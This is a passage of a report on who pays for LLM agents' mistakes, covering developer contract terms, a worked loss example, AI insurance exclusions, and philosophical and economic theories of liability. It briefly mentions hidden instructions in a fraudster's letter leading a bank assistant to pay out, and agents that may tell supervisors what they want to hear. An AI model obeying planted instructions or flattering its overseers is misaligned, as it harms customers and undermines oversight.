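A firm that has to compensate someone for an LLM system's mistake will often try to recover the money from another firm. Developers, integrators and deployers agree in their contracts how much of a loss they can pass on, and they can buy insurance for part of the rest.

### What the clauses do

Suppose the bank buys its assistant from an integrator, which pays a developer for access to the model. Each sale has its own contract. The examples below come from the published business terms of three developers: OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026) and the May 2025 version of its Services Agreement, Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, and Google Cloud's service terms.

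| Clause | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Permitted uses | Limits what the customer may do with the service | Google Cloud forbids using its generative AI for clinical purposes |
| Warranty | Makes a promise about the service, with a remedy if it proves untrue | OpenAI promises that its services will broadly match their documentation |
| Disclaimer | Rejects promises that the law might otherwise imply | Anthropic supplies its models "as is" |
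| Cap on damages | Limits how much one side can recover from the other | Anthropic and OpenAI set it at the customer's payments over the previous 12 months |
| Indemnity | Commits one side to cover the other's costs if an outsider sues | Anthropic defends customers accused of infringing copyright |
| Audit right | Lets the customer inspect the supplier or see an auditor's findings | OpenAI provides its latest security audit reports once a year on request |

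These clauses protect the bank less than their names suggest. A model that gets the bank's savings rules wrong probably still matches its documentation, in which case the bank has no warranty claim. OpenAI's audit reports cover its security controls, not how its model handles refunds. These reports are not enough for an EU bank that relies on an LLM system for a critical function, because EU financial rules require its contract to include rights of access, inspection and audit.

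### Who pays when an agent acts wrongly

All three developers leave most of this loss with their customers, though Anthropic does so without a clause specifically about agents.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsibility for an agent's actions | "You are responsible for actions they take" | The customer answers for all activity under its account and decides where outputs need human review | The customer is "solely responsible" |
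| When the developer covers an outsider's claim | Intellectual property | Intellectual property | Intellectual property |
| When the customer covers an outsider's claim | Claims about its applications or content, or about use that breaks the agreement | Claims about its inputs, or about use that breaks Anthropic's policies | Claims about its data or applications, or about use that breaks Google's policies |
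| Trial versions | No indemnity and no liability | No indemnity; at most $1,000 | No indemnity; at most $25,000, with some exceptions |

Anthropic's limit for trial versions is in its *Service Specific Terms*. OpenAI's sentence about actions applies to its Dots agents and related features. A business that builds its own agent on OpenAI's model is responsible for activity under its account and for how it uses the output.

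Google has addressed agents most explicitly, adding terms for them to Google Cloud in April 2025 and a definition of "Agentic AI Services" in early 2026. The terms exclude an agent's actions from "Generated Output", the category that Google's indemnity for infringing content covers. Google may therefore defend a customer whose agent writes an article that copies someone else's, but not one whose agent deletes a supplier's files. According to ConductAtlas' *Google Cloud Terms*, a machine-written summary, Google extended the indemnity that customers give Google to breaches involving agents in October 2026.

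Developers can partly defend this division, because the bank chooses whether its assistant can make refunds, and the developer cannot see that choice or price the risk. But the bank cannot inspect the model's training, and these terms give it little help even when the model was the main cause of a loss. A large bank may be able to negotiate a higher cap for certain failures, but a small firm usually has to accept the standard terms.

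The public may also learn little about how these clauses work in practice. OpenAI and Anthropic send most contract disputes to arbitration, which is usually private and sets no precedent for later customers.

### Following one loss through the contracts

Suppose a model update makes the bank's assistant give 2,000 customers the wrong answer about savings penalties, and they lose £400 each before anyone notices. The bank pays them £800,000 in compensation.

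The bank paid the integrator £150,000 over the past year, and the integrator paid the developer £30,000. Both contracts limit claims to 12 months' fees, so the bank can claim up to £150,000 from the integrator, and the integrator can claim up to £30,000 from the developer. How the loss is divided depends on which company breached its contract.

| Who ends up paying | Neither supplier broke its contract | Only the integrator did | Both did |
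|---|---|---|---|
| Bank | £800,000 | £650,000 | £650,000 |
| Integrator | £0 | £150,000 | £120,000 |
| Developer | £0 | £0 | £30,000 |

The middle column would apply if the integrator had promised to test every update and skipped this one. The last column is unlikely to apply, because the developer disclaimed any promise that its model would be accurate. Even if it did, the developer would pay less than 4% of the loss. If the price of the model halved, so would the developer's maximum payment, although the assistant could do just as much damage.

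Firms in the integrator's position write similar terms for their own customers. Linear (2026), which makes project management software, added AI terms that apply to existing customers from July 2026. It promised to defend customers against intellectual property claims and extended its liability limits to protect them as well as itself. Mutual limits can be less fair than they sound, because they mainly help the side more likely to cause a large loss, and with an AI product that may well be the supplier.

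A dispute over ordinary software shows how much a liability cap can matter. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed millions of Windows computers. Delta Air Lines cancelled about 7,000 flights and estimated its losses at $500 million or more. CrowdStrike replied that its contract with Delta capped its liability in the single-digit millions of dollars. In 2025 a judge in Georgia allowed Delta to pursue a claim of gross negligence, which could let it recover more than the cap. OpenAI's 2025 agreement exempts gross negligence and wilful misconduct from its cap. Anthropic's terms exempt only indemnities, though a court or arbitrator might refuse to apply the cap to deliberate harm.

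An indemnity can also move a loss from the developer to a much smaller firm. If the bank's customers sued OpenAI and won, OpenAI's 2025 agreement could let it recover the full £800,000 from the integrator, because the claim concerned the integrator's application and the cap does not apply to indemnities. The integrator would owe more than five times what it earned from the bank that year. Anthropic's indemnity is narrower, but it includes claims related to "inputs", which cover anything the integrator's users submit. Anthropic could argue that this includes a fraudster's letter with a hidden instruction. Courts often read indemnities narrowly when the firm seeking the money was itself careless, so neither developer could be sure of recovering everything.

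None of these clauses binds the bank's customers, who never agreed to the developer's terms. If customers have legal grounds to sue the developer, they can claim their whole loss, and the contracts affect only which firm reimburses the other afterwards. The bank's terms with its customers cannot fully protect it either. In the UK, a business cannot exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence, and unfair terms do not bind consumers.

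### Shared responsibility

Many of these terms build on the *shared responsibility model* from cloud computing, in which a supplier and its customer divide security work. For example, Amazon's cloud division secures its buildings, machines and basic software, while the customer secures its own data, accounts and settings. Customers do less of this work when they buy a finished application than when they rent a bare machine.

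This division works reasonably well when it is obvious who is responsible for each failure. In 2019 an attacker used a badly configured firewall to copy Capital One's data on about 100 million Americans from Amazon's cloud. The bank was responsible for the firewall settings, and a US banking regulator fined it $80 million.

Microsoft has adapted the shared responsibility model to AI by separating the underlying platform, the application built on it and the way people use it. Vercel, which hosts websites and applications, has rewritten its terms to "clarify shared responsibility" when AI acts on a customer's account, whether the AI is Vercel's own or a tool the customer connected. It helps customers to know that connecting an outside agent is their own decision.

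A fixed division of responsibility works less well for a model's behaviour. If a planted instruction leads a bank's assistant to pay a fraudster, the developer, the integrator and the bank could each have prevented it, and each firm's best precaution depends on what the other two have done.

Updates make the division harder still, because the developer can change a model that the bank has already tested. Under OpenAI's 2025 agreement, a customer receives notice if an update "materially reduces" what the service can do, and has five business days to decide whether to leave. An update that made the assistant more willing to grant refunds might not count as a reduction, so the bank could get neither notice nor a right to leave.

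A better contract would make the firm that changes something responsible for testing the change. The developer could give 60 days' notice of a new version, keep the old one running meanwhile and pay for failures on an agreed set of tests. The bank would do the same when it changed a prompt or added a tool. This would stop the bank from bearing the cost of a change it never knew about, but the developer would have to pay to run several versions at once, and the contract would not settle who pays for a failure that no test had covered.

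### What ordinary policies exclude

The bank may hope that its insurer will pay for any remaining loss. Businesses commonly buy *general liability* insurance, which covers claims for bodily injury, property damage, and "personal and advertising injury", a category that includes defamation. Older policies rarely mentioned AI, so an insurer could have to cover a risk it had never priced. Fenwick, a law firm, compares this to "silent cyber", when ordinary policies might cover hacking because they did not exclude it.

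Insurers are now removing the ambiguity. ISO, which writes standard policy wording that many American insurers use, prepared generative AI exclusions with a proposed start date of 1 January 2026, as PropertyCasualty360 (2025) reported. The broadest, CG 40 47, removes cover for all three kinds of injury if they arise out of generative AI. The definition covers any trained system "with the ability to create content or responses", according to *Verisk to Roll Out New General Liability Exclusions for Generative AI Exposures*, an article from Big "I", a trade association for insurance agents. That plainly includes the bank's assistant, and it would also include a chatbot that an employee used to draft a leaflet.

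Each insurer decides whether to add the exclusions. MoneyGeek's *Your Business Insurance May Have Dropped AI Coverage in January 2026* gives the hypothetical example of a five-person marketing firm that discovers the exclusion only after a competitor sues over an AI-written advertisement. Insurance Journal's *Insurer Interest in AI Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent* (2026) quotes Alana McMullin, an insurance lawyer who has seen more and more insurers ask state regulators for permission to use the wording. An Australian trade report, *Industry moves to carve out silent AI risks*, also describes insurers moving from discussion to action. These accounts show a trend but don't establish how many policies now contain an exclusion.

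For many LLM failures, general liability insurance would not have paid anyway.

| Loss | Policy most likely to respond | Possible gap |
|---|---|---|
| A shop's chatbot gives unsafe instructions and a customer is burned | General liability | The new exclusion |
| An AI summary falsely calls someone a criminal | General liability or media liability | The new exclusion, in a general liability policy |
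| The assistant's wrong answer costs savers £800,000 | Professional liability | An AI exclusion in that policy, or a limit below £800,000 |
| A hidden instruction makes the assistant pay a fraudster | Crime or cyber | Wording that requires a fraudster to deceive an employee |

The last gap could affect firms that replace staff with agents. A crime policy may pay when a fraudster tricks a clerk, but coverage may be open to dispute when the fraudster tricks software. The bank should ask its insurers about such cases in writing before launch and consider their answers when setting the assistant's refund limits.

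Some insurers have gone further than ISO. W. R. Berkley, an American insurer, drafted an "absolute" exclusion of any actual or alleged use of AI from professional liability and directors' policies. Almost every large company now uses AI somewhere, so wording that broad could leave a policyholder disputing claims that have little to do with AI.

### Specialist cover and AIUC-1

Other insurers sell cover specifically for AI. The German reinsurer Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering policies backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London. These policies can pay legal costs and damages if an AI tool performs worse than it did when Armilla assessed it. Such a policy could help in the savings account example, where an update made the assistant less accurate, but it would be less help if the assistant had given the same wrong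 answer from the start.

An insurer normally starts with the expected loss when setting a price. If a deployer has a 2% chance of losing £500,000 in a given year, the expected loss is £10,000. The insurer then adds its expenses, a profit and a margin for uncertainty. If the true probability could be anywhere from 0.5% to 8%, the expected loss ranges from £2,500 to £40,000, and a cautious insurer will charge for the upper part of that range or refuse cover. Good tests can narrow the range, so they can make insurance cheaper even when they don't make the system safer.

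The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), an American start-up, has built its business on this idea. Its standard for agents, *AIUC-1*, covers data and privacy, security, safety, reliability, accountability and effects on society. An agent's vendor has to show an auditor that it has the required controls, and testers attack the agent to see whether those controls work. The tests continue after certification, so the standard suits changing models better than a single inspection would. The results help insurers decide whether to cover the agent and at what price. In February 2026 the voice software company ElevenLabs announced that it had obtained insurance for its agents this way.

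AIUC has advertised cover of up to $50 million. That limit far exceeds the bank's £800,000 loss, but it is a poor guide to how much cover a typical customer can buy or which exclusions apply. Insurers publish very little about their prices, the number of policies they have sold or the claims they have paid. Without that information, nobody outside the industry can tell whether certified agents cause fewer losses.

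### Whether insurers will enforce good practice

Supporters of this approach hope that insurers will make companies careful without waiting for new laws. An insurer loses money if it covers a badly controlled agent, so it has a reason to look closely, and it can refuse cover or charge more. An auditor paid by the developer has a weaker reason to find fault. Fire safety offers an encouraging precedent. Insurers supported the founding of Underwriters Laboratories in the 1890s, and its tests of electrical products became widely accepted safety standards.

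Cyber insurance is a closer comparison, and its record is mixed. After a wave of ransomware attacks around 2020, many insurers began to require *multi-factor authentication*, meaning a second proof of identity as well as a password. They could also punish false statements about security. In 2022 the insurer Travelers went to court to cancel a manufacturer's policy, alleging that the firm had misstated its use of this protection, and the two sides agreed to cancel it. Yet the Royal United Services Institute, a British research centre, concluded in 2021 that cyber insurance had improved security less than many had hoped. Insurers that compete for customers may also relax their requirements when prices fall.

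AI insurers face the same temptation, with much less evidence about which controls work. They have few past claims, and data about one model may not predict how its successor behaves. An insurer can also protect itself by excluding AI altogether, which is cheaper than inspecting every customer's agents but does nothing to make them safer. Fenwick finds exclusions more common than explicit cover. An organisation that both writes a standard and arranges the insurance may have a further conflict of interest if other companies pay for the losses, because it earns more when more agents pass the standard.

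Shared models create a more serious difficulty. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 deployers, each with a 2% chance of losing £500,000 in a year. If their failures are independent, the insurer can expect 20 claims totalling £10 million, with less than a one in 1,000 chance of paying more than £17.5 million. If all 1,000 instead use the same model and would fail together because of one faulty update, the expected loss is still £10 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 98% of years and £500 million in the other 2%. It then needs far more capital to offer the same cover, or it has to limit how many customers of one developer it insures.

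The CrowdStrike failure caused a loss of this kind. Parametrix, a company that analyses cloud risks for insurers, estimated that it cost the largest American companies $5.4 billion, of which insurance would cover only 10–20%. An LLM developer's faulty update could similarly affect thousands of deployers in a day, and their agents might keep making payments or sending messages until someone stopped them.

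Some potential claims also exceed the insurance that developers can buy. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had arranged up to $300 million of cover for AI risks, although one of its sources put the figure much lower. A month earlier, Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a single copyright lawsuit by authors. A catastrophe could cost far more than either sum, and a developer might be unable to pay what its insurance didn't cover.

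A policy's limit also weakens the insurer's reason to demand precautions. If the policy covers only the first $50 million of any loss, a safeguard that would reduce a $5 billion disaster to a $1 billion one saves the insurer nothing. The insurer still has reason to insist on refund limits, logs and tested stop procedures, which prevent the smaller losses it expects to pay for, but it has much less reason to fund research into whether a model might escape its developer's control.

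## How responsibility should be divided among developers, deployers and users

Developers' standard contracts leave most of the cost of an agent's mistakes with the firm that deployed it. This mainly reflects bargaining power, so it doesn't settle who ought to answer for a mistake or pay for it. Philosophers have mostly asked who deserves blame when nobody intended or expected the harm, while economists have asked which rule would prevent the most harm at the lowest cost. A good division of responsibility has to be reasonably fair in assigning blame and reasonably cost-effective in preventing harm.

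### The responsibility gap

People usually think it unfair to hold someone responsible for something outside their control. Matthias's *The responsibility gap* (2004) applied this principle to machines that learn. With an ordinary machine, the manufacturer describes how it will behave, and an operator who uses it as described accepts responsibility for the results. For example, someone who burns down their house with an ordinary candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

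Matthias then imagines a lift that learns from the traffic in an office building. One day it leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had adjusted its own settings since leaving the factory. Matthias concludes that nobody had enough control over the lift to be justly responsible for the loss. He calls this a *responsibility gap* and thinks society will have to live with such gaps, because giving up learning machines is unrealistic.

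Unlike the lift, most LLMs do not keep training while customers use them. But the bank still cannot predict everything its assistant will write, and the assistant's developer may be unable to explain a particular answer. If responsibility required control over each output, neither firm would be responsible for much of what the assistant writes.

That requirement seems too strict. The bank decided to let the assistant pay refunds, and it set the limit. Matthias concedes in a footnote that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without proper warnings. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) gives the example of a manager who puts a car on the road knowing that nobody can adequately predict its behaviour. The manager can deserve blame for that decision even if a later crash comes as a surprise.

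Santoni de Sio and Mecacci also argue that Matthias described only one of several responsibility gaps. Even when nobody deserves blame, a doctor may be unable to explain a diagnosis to a patient because the software behind it is opaque. A public office may be unable to justify a decision because a private supplier built the system that shaped it. Engineers may never have seen preventing harm as part of their job. Compensation alone fixes none of these problems, though it matters a great deal to the person who was hurt.

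Some philosophers are less worried about responsibility gaps. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*, Daniel Tigard denies that technology creates them. Thomas Simpson and Vincent Müller accept that they exist but compare them to the collapse of a well-built bridge, for which nobody may be to blame. They think such gaps are acceptable if engineers have made the risk as low as is technically feasible and no one bears an unfair share of it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci reply that people broadly agree on what careful bridge-building involves but dispute the standard of care for AI. They also worry about letting engineers set that standard themselves.

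John Danaher argues in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* that some responsibility gaps are welcome. A doctor who must choose which of two patients gets the last bed may feel guilty for years, and letting a machine decide could spare the doctor that guilt. The argument is humane, but the hospital would still have chosen the machine and its rules, so someone should have to defend those choices to the patients.

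Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, thinks the real difficulty is that too many people are responsible. He gives the example of a lorry driver who kills a child through bad luck. The driver is not at fault, but it would be callous to tell the parents that the death had nothing to do with him. The driver owes them an account of what happened and an assurance that he had taken care. Kiener argues that people must answer for a harm if they caused it and had a duty to guard against it, even if they did everything right. When an autonomous lorry kills someone, those responsible could include its programmers, testers and users.

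Kiener's view fits accountability well, because a person can owe an explanation without deserving a penalty. "We could not have known" may therefore be an answer to the bank customers' questions, but it is not a reason to refuse to hear them. In practice, though, when 50 people owe an explanation, each can leave it to the others.

### The problem of many hands

The political theorist Dennis Thompson named this difficulty *the problem of many hands*. In *Moral Responsibility of Public Officials* (1980), he observed that so many officials contribute to a government's decisions that it is hard to hold any of them responsible for the result. Nissenbaum, in *Accountability in a computerized society* (1996), extended the idea to software, which large teams usually build. Ethics Unwrapped's *Therac-25*, a case study of a radiation machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, lists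 Nissenbaum's other barriers to accountability: treating bugs as inevitable, blaming the computer, and letting companies own software without being liable for it.

LLM systems add more parties who could be responsible for a harm and more ways for them to avoid that responsibility. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes how the engineers, the service provider and the user can each minimise their own part by pointing to the model's complexity. When agents pass work to other agents, it is even harder to tell whose instruction led to the harm.

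*Designing Responsibility* (Thompson, 2017) shows that many of the usual excuses fail. If "someone else would have done it" excused one person, it would excuse each of the others in turn, and nobody would be responsible. Ignorance excuses people only if they had no good reason to expect that kind of mistake. If a bank manager knows that fraudsters hide instructions in letters, failing to foresee the exact wording is no excuse. Officials who say they had no choice usually mean that all their options were unpleasant, and they still have to defend the one they picked.

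Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, likewise think that theorists have been too quick to conclude that responsibility is lost when people act together. Thompson accepts, however, that a disaster can be far larger than the sum of the individual failures behind it. He proposes making named people responsible for finding and correcting faults in how an organisation works. If they neglect a known fault, it is clear whom to blame for the next failure. These overseers need to be both independent and well informed, which is difficult because the people who know an organisation best tend to have friends there.

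At OpenAI, such an overseer could have been responsible for ensuring that someone compared the warnings from May, June and July 2026. The remedy works less well between companies, because the bank cannot appoint anyone to correct faults at the developer.

### Blame and credit for users

According to the University of Oxford's *Tackling the ethical dilemma of responsibility in Large Language Models*, Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues argued in 2023 that users can deserve blame for using an LLM's text harmfully or failing to check it, but cannot take full credit when the text is good.

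It is reasonable to blame users for a model's bad output without giving them equal credit for its good output, because credit requires skill or effort and a user can be at fault simply for not checking. An employee who asks a model for a report and sends it unread has shown no skill if the report is good, but has skipped an easy check if it contains an invented court case. This argument is weaker when the user has put a lot of work into the result or has no easy way to check it. A lawyer can look up a citation, but a bank customer cannot easily verify what the bank's assistant says about the bank's rules.

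### Four tests

Most proposals for dividing responsibility rely on some mixture of control, knowledge, benefit, and the ability to prevent or pay for harm.

| Test | What it asks | How it applies to the bank's refund assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Control | Who could have changed what happened? | The developer controls training; the bank controls the refund limit |
| Knowledge | Who knew of the risk, or should have? | The developer sees failures across many customers; the bank sees its own complaints |
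| Benefit | Who gains from taking the risk? | The bank saves wages; the developer earns fees |
| Ability to prevent or pay | Who can reduce the harm most cheaply, or compensate for it? | Both can prevent some of it; the bank can probably pay for most individual losses |

Each criterion can mislead if used alone. If only actual knowledge counted, a developer could reduce its responsibility by running fewer tests, so the criterion has to include what a careful firm would have found out. Ability to pay is a good reason to make a firm compensate a victim promptly, but it does not show that the firm did anything wrong. Benefit is most useful as a criterion when nobody was careless, because it seems unfair for one side to keep the gains from a risky activity while a stranger bears the losses.

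### What liability does to precautions

Economists concentrate on prevention. Judge Hand's formula weighs the cost of a precaution against the expected harm it would prevent. It comes from the Second Circuit's *United States v. Carroll Towing Co* (1947), a case about a barge that sank in New York harbour. Workers for two other companies had secured the barge carelessly, and it drifted into a tanker, whose propeller pierced the barge's hull. The barge's attendant had been away for 21 hours, so nobody noticed the leak in time to call the tugs that could have kept it afloat.

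The court decided that the barge's owner should have had someone aboard during working hours in such a busy harbour. The owner recovered the full cost of the collision from the other two companies but bore a third of the loss from the sinking. This division is sensible because it separates the harm each party could have prevented. If a flaw in a model caused one wrongful refund and the bank ignored the alert, the bank should bear more of the cost of the 300 refunds that followed.

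The American legal scholar Guido Calabresi analysed accident law as a whole in 1970, aiming to minimise the total cost of accidents, precautions, insurance and administration, according to an encyclopedia entry on FindLaw. This led to the idea of the *cheapest cost avoider*, the party who can prevent an accident at the lowest cost and should therefore bear the loss if it happens. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell, 2005) points out that this idea assumes either party could prevent the accident alone. With LLM systems, the developer and the deployer can usually each prevent only part of the harm.

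*Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) compares the two main liability rules by how each would affect a firm's behaviour. Suppose a firm spends x on care, the probability of an accident is then p(x), and an accident causes harm h. The best level of care, x\*, minimises the total cost x + p(x)h.

Under strict liability, the firm pays for both care and accidents, so it chooses x\* to minimise its own costs. If courts require x\* under a negligence rule, a firm that spends x\* pays nothing for accidents. A firm that spends less pays for them, so its total cost is at least x\* + p(x\*)h, which is more than x\*. The firm therefore chooses x\* under negligence too. The two rules produce the same care, provided the court sets the right standard and can tell whether the firm met it.

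Strict liability and negligence differ in how much they limit use of the assistant. Suppose each conversation with the bank's assistant is worth 12p to the bank. Proper care costs 5p per conversation and still leaves a 1 in 4,000 chance that a customer loses £400, an expected harm of 10p. Under strict liability, the bank bears both costs, an average of 15p per conversation, so it gives up the service or limits it to more valuable questions. Under negligence, a careful bank pays only the 5p and keeps the assistant running, although the bank and its customers together lose an average of 3p per conversation.

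Strict liability is also easier for courts to apply, because they have to measure the harm but not work out the ideal amount of testing. This is a considerable advantage when the developer holds the test results. But people who expect full compensation have less reason to be careful, so Shavell considers a version in which careless victims cannot recover damages. No liability rule based only on care leads both sides to choose the right amount of activity as well as the right amount of care.

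American courts have traditionally reserved strict liability for activities that are both dangerous and uncommon. In *The Mistaken Restriction of Strict Liability to Uncommon Activities*, Shavell (2018) argues against the second condition. Applied to LLM systems, that condition would have the odd effect of making it harder to sue over a risky kind of agent as more firms adopted it.

Neither rule works well if the firm cannot pay for the damage it causes. Suppose a developer with $50 million in assets releases a model that has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $10 billion in damage. A $1 million safeguard would halve that chance and save society $5 million on average. But the developer can never pay more than $50 million, so the safeguard reduces its expected liability by only $25,000. *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell, 1984) lists this inability to pay, along with the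 chance of never being sued, among the factors that determine whether liability or regulation works better. If a government relies on victims' lawsuits to control the most severe risks, firms will probably take too few precautions, even under strict liability.

### An invented example

Suppose that 1,000 companies deploy agents built on the same model, and each has a 2% chance per year of losing $1 million. A deployer can pay $5,000 a year for a spending limit that cuts its chance of a loss by 1.5 percentage points, saving it an average of $15,000 a year. The developer can pay $300,000 once to fix a weakness in the model, which cuts every deployer's chance of a loss by 0.3 points and saves them an average of $3 million a year in total. The figures are invented, and the table assumes that the two reductions add together.

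| Precautions | Chance of a loss for each deployer | Expected losses in a year | Cost of precautions in the first year | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | $20 million | $0 | $20 million |
| Developer's repair only | 1.7% | $17 million | $0.3 million | $17.3 million |
| Spending limits only | 0.5% | $5 million | $5 million | $10 million |
| Both | 0.2% | $2 million | $5.3 million | $7.3 million |

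Both precautions save more than they cost, and the repair pays for itself in just over five weeks. But if only deployers are liable, they will add spending limits and the developer may do nothing. The repair would cost the developer $300,000 and save it nothing, because its contracts prevent deployers from recovering their losses from it.

A cap on damages is not much better than a complete bar. If each deployer can recover at most its annual fees of $20,000, the repair, which prevents about three losses a year, saves the developer about $60,000 a year and takes five years to pay for itself. The developer will probably have retired the model by then.

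Deployers could offer to pay for the repair, but it is worth $3,000 a year to each, so 100 of them would have to join together to cover the cost within a year. Each would prefer to let the others pay, since the repair helps everyone. They may also not know that the weakness exists. A developer that could prove its model was safer might charge more for it, but most customers would struggle to measure a difference of 0.3 percentage points.

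If the developer held all the liability, deployers would have no financial reason to add spending limits, which prevent five times as much harm as the repair does. The developer could require limits in its contracts, but it would have to check whether 1,000 deployers were complying.

Sharing each loss can solve both problems in this example. If deployers bear a share s, a spending limit is worthwhile for them when s × $15,000 is more than $5,000, so s must be above one third. The repair pays for itself within a year when (1 − s) × $3 million is more than $300,000, so s must be below 90%. Any share between these figures, including an even split, leads to both precautions.

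Such a range does not always exist. If the limit cost $12,000 and the repair $900,000, both would still be worth having, but deployers would adopt the limit only if they bore more than 80% of each loss, and the developer would make the repair only if it bore more than 30%, so no split could achieve both. Courts could instead hold a firm liable for the whole loss for omitting a clearly worthwhile precaution, but only if they knew the precaution existed. A duty to disclose known weaknesses may therefore do as much to get the repair made as the exact division of the loss.

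### An agent and its principal

*Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) compares a deployer or user to a *principal*, someone who gets another party to act on their behalf. A principal usually knows less than the agent about what the agent is doing. Companies deal with this by choosing employees carefully, supervising them and rewarding good work. But an LLM agent may behave differently when someone rewords a request, and it may tell its supervisor what they want to hear. Unlike a human agent, it also never consented to the relationship.

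American law already makes principals liable for carelessly choosing or supervising people, and Gabison and Xian apply these duties to software. A bank might be negligent in choosing a general chatbot to assess mortgages without checking whether it could do the job. How closely the bank has to supervise the chatbot would depend on the possible harm. Gabison and Xian think an agent that designs a public library and orders the building materials needs more supervision than one that books a holiday.

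When a coordinating agent assigns work to other agents, the principal may see only the coordinating agent's summary. Gabison and Xian warn that holding only that agent's provider liable would give the makers of the other agents little reason to improve them. They based much of their analysis on hypothetical cases and did not expect systems of a hundred or more agents to become practical soon. A year later, about 1,200 OpenAI agents were exchanging messages on an improvised board. Nobody could read every message at that scale, so a duty to supervise has to mean limiting and monitoring the whole group.

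### The competing proposals

Strict liability for developers is the most attractive proposal when the harm comes from the model itself. Gabison and Xian note that users often cannot detect a defect in an agent or change how it works, so the provider may be the cheapest cost avoider. Under strict liability, victims would not have to prove what went wrong inside a system that even its maker may not understand. Providers object that they cannot estimate the cost of liability because they cannot predict what customers will do with a model. This objection has some force, since the same model might suggest recipes for one firm and make payments for another, but it is weaker for a known flaw that appears in almost every use.

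Holding deployers liable first is simple. A bank's customer knows the bank and may never have heard of the developer. The bank also chose the task, connected the tools and gains from the savings. But some deployers are small firms that buy a model on fixed terms. Norhashim reports in *AI Governance Roundtable #1* that participants at a discussion in Singapore worried that deployers with few developers to choose from face "take it or leave it" contracts. If the law holds only the deployer liable, the developer in the invented example has no reason to make its repair.

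BSA, a trade association for software companies, argues in *Effective Accountability Along the AI Value Chain* that a company's duties should match its role and depend on what it knows and controls. Deployers, for example, can review outputs, organise human oversight and receive complaints. BSA compares this to privacy law, which gives different duties to the company that decides how to use personal data and the company that processes it on the other's instructions.

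This is a good basis for rules about precautions, because a legal duty is useless if the company cannot carry it out. It is less helpful after an accident, since BSA does not explain who should compensate a victim when every company did its job or when two of them failed together. BSA's members also benefit if lawmakers define their roles narrowly. If a developer knows little about how deployers use its model, that is partly the developer's choice, because it could ask them for incident reports.

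A developer's responsibility depends heavily on what kind of supplier it is. Participants at the Singapore roundtable asked whether a model is more like a raw material or a specially designed component. A steel company is not normally responsible for the design of a car, but the brake maker may be responsible for faulty brakes. A developer is much closer to the brake maker, because it decides what its model refuses and whose instructions the model follows, and often only the developer knows the model's weaknesses. The comparison is weaker for openly published models, which customers can inspect and retrain.

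Percy and d'Avila Garcez (2026), in *The AI Accountability Ecosystem in the Era of Large Language Models*, also want each firm in the supply chain to answer for its own contribution. They would hold users responsible too, since users can deliberately manipulate a model, but would not excuse developers. They warn against making people responsible without giving them real power, as might happen to a therapist who has to step in whenever one of several chatbots produces a dangerous reply.

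*Joint and several liability*, which the EU's new Product Liability Directive includes, lets the victim recover the whole loss from any of the responsible firms. Gabison and Xian expect courts to use it when they cannot separate each agent's contribution. It spares victims from having to reconstruct a chain of prompts and updates, which the firms are better placed to do. The disadvantage is that a firm with a small share of the fault may have to pay the whole loss. If an integrator that caused 90% of a loss goes bankrupt, a bank that caused the other 10% pays all of it. That is hard on the bank, but otherwise the victim, who caused none of the loss, would bear the integrator's share. The bank also chose the integrator and could have required it to carry insurance.

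Legal personhood for AI would make an agent itself liable. The European Parliament raised a version of the idea for robots in 2017. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) warns that responsibility for autonomous agents could become so diffuse that it loses its force. The best argument for personhood is that it could give victims a single defendant with a compulsory insurance fund, much as company law lets people sue a firm without identifying every shareholder. Personhood would be most useful for an agent with no identifiable owner.

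The money to compensate victims would still have to come from people, and lawmakers could require them to insure an agent without making it a legal person. A developer might also put a dangerous agent in a separate legal person that holds only $10,000 and leave victims to claim against that. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026) argues that responsibility belongs with designers, deployers, users and institutions rather than the systems themselves. Even someone who disagrees with the paper about the nature of AI could reject personhood for now, because personhood would weaken the incentives of the people who can prevent harm. Gabison and Xian point out that attempts to treat an AI system as a distinct entity have failed and will probably keep failing.

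Under the most promising arrangement, an injured person could claim the full loss from the deployer, and also from the developer if a flaw in the model contributed. The firms would then divide the cost according to the precautions each failed to take, judged by duties that fit their roles. Contracts could adjust the shares, but lawmakers should not let them reduce the developer's share to almost nothing when its model was at fault. Gabison and Xian use the Coase theorem, which holds that parties can bargain their way to a good allocation of risk, to argue that the law must first make the parties' rights clear.

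### Whom people blame

Public opinion about who is responsible affects whom people complain about and what juries decide, though it does not settle the question. Shi, Xiao and colleagues (2026), in *The Siren Song of LLMs*, showed 34 participants pairs of chatbot replies in eleven scenarios. One reply in each pair was manipulative, for example by flattering the user or pressing for private information. Some participants held companies and developers responsible, some the model and some the users, and they often described responsibility as shared or unclear. The sample is too small to show how common each view is.

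Experiments on other kinds of AI suggest that people are willing to blame a machine. In *Human Perceptions on Moral Responsibility of AI* (2021), Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha gave participants descriptions of bail decisions made by people and by software. Participants blamed software and people about equally for the same task, but were more inclined to give people responsibility for what should happen in future.

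People may also put too much blame on the person nearest the machine. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) studied judgements about crashes in which a driver and an automated car shared control, and found that people blamed the driver more than the car when both made mistakes. This fits the idea of the moral crumple zone, although a driver who can see the road may have more power to prevent an accident than a clerk approving refunds. Both tendencies could let companies escape some of the blame, because blame placed on the software or the clerk may never reach the managers who designed the process.

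### Four cases

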